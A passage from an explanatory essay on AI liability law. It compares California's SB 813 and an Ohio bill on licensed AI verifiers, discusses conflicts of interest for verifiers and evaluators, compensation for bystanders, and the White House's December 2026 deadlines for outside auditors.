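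The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, responded to SB 813 by arguing that a company can already use its compliance with good verifier standards to persuade a court that it was careful, and that injured people should not lose their rights because of bad standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes this argument and largely agrees with it. It is a strong argument against immunity, but it does not address developers' main wish, which is to know their legal position before they release a product. If compliance is only evidence, they have to release the product without knowing whether a jury might accept that evidence five years later.

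Technology companies opposed SB 813 too, even when it offered them immunity. The trade group TechNet wanted California to rely on established bodies such as ISO, and complained that the bill left industry out of the new organisations. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care". Such terms could leave companies unsure how to qualify for the immunity, which would make it of little use to them.

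### Verifiers that need customers

Developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. California's final law partly addresses this problem by allowing verifiers to charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. A verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Shipowners can similarly switch between classification societies. An industry needs some organisation to capture a standards committee, but a developer can look for a lenient verifier on its own.

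Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's own agents. This doesn't mean that METR was biased, and it may have had no other practical way to do the work. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government or pooled funds. That would let them criticise a developer without losing income.

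Ohio's bill relies more on punishment. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had approved caused a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem first. This is a poor test of a verifier's quality. A verifier that approved 100 systems, each with a 1% annual chance of causing such a harm, would have a 63% chance of at least one in any year. Almost every busy verifier, good or bad, would risk losing its licence, and the attorney general would probably excuse most of them. Comparing the rate of harm among each verifier's clients would be fairer, once there were enough data.

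Verifiers might keep their standards up to date more easily than committees do. Under the Ohio bill, a verifier could change its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. But a verifier could also use this freedom to relax its requirements, and one that tightened them would risk losing clients.

### Who pays the victims?

A group of Californian civil-society organisations imagined a certified armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. Under the first version of SB 813, the developer would not have been liable to the victims' families unless it had intended the crash, even if the state had already begun to revoke the verifier's designation. The same rule would have applied to more ordinary accidents, such as a certified care-home robot dropping a patient.

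Ball's newsletter also suggested having AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its customers. A reader replied that this does not help a bystander, who has no contract with anyone. If a careless developer does not pay for the bystander's injury, the bystander does, although only the developer could have made the product safer. Ball had said the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a bystander would have no say in the amount.

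Legislatures can limit lawsuits and still provide for victims. When Congress restricted claims against the makers of childhood vaccines in 1986, it also set up a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. Neither the first version of SB 813 nor the Ohio bill included a fund or required developers to carry insurance. Adding a fund would address the objection about compensation, but it would address the one about incentives only if developers with worse records had to pay more into it.

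### The White House deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know the standards. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

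The commitments do not directly change anyone's liability. A voluntary agreement with the President cannot preempt state tort law as a federal statute can, and hiring an auditor gives a company no immunity or presumption. California's new law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Its sentence about lawsuits will then cover these audits only if they follow a standard identified under that law. Michigan's and Utah's presumptions probably won't help, because they concern the safety of a product and these standards cover a company's internal controls.

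Either side could still use the audits in court as ordinary evidence. A company with a clean report would use it to show it took care, and would have a better defence against punitive damages. A plaintiff could ask for the full report and look for warnings the company did not act on. If one of the six missed the deadline, a plaintiff could point out that the other five had found an auditor.
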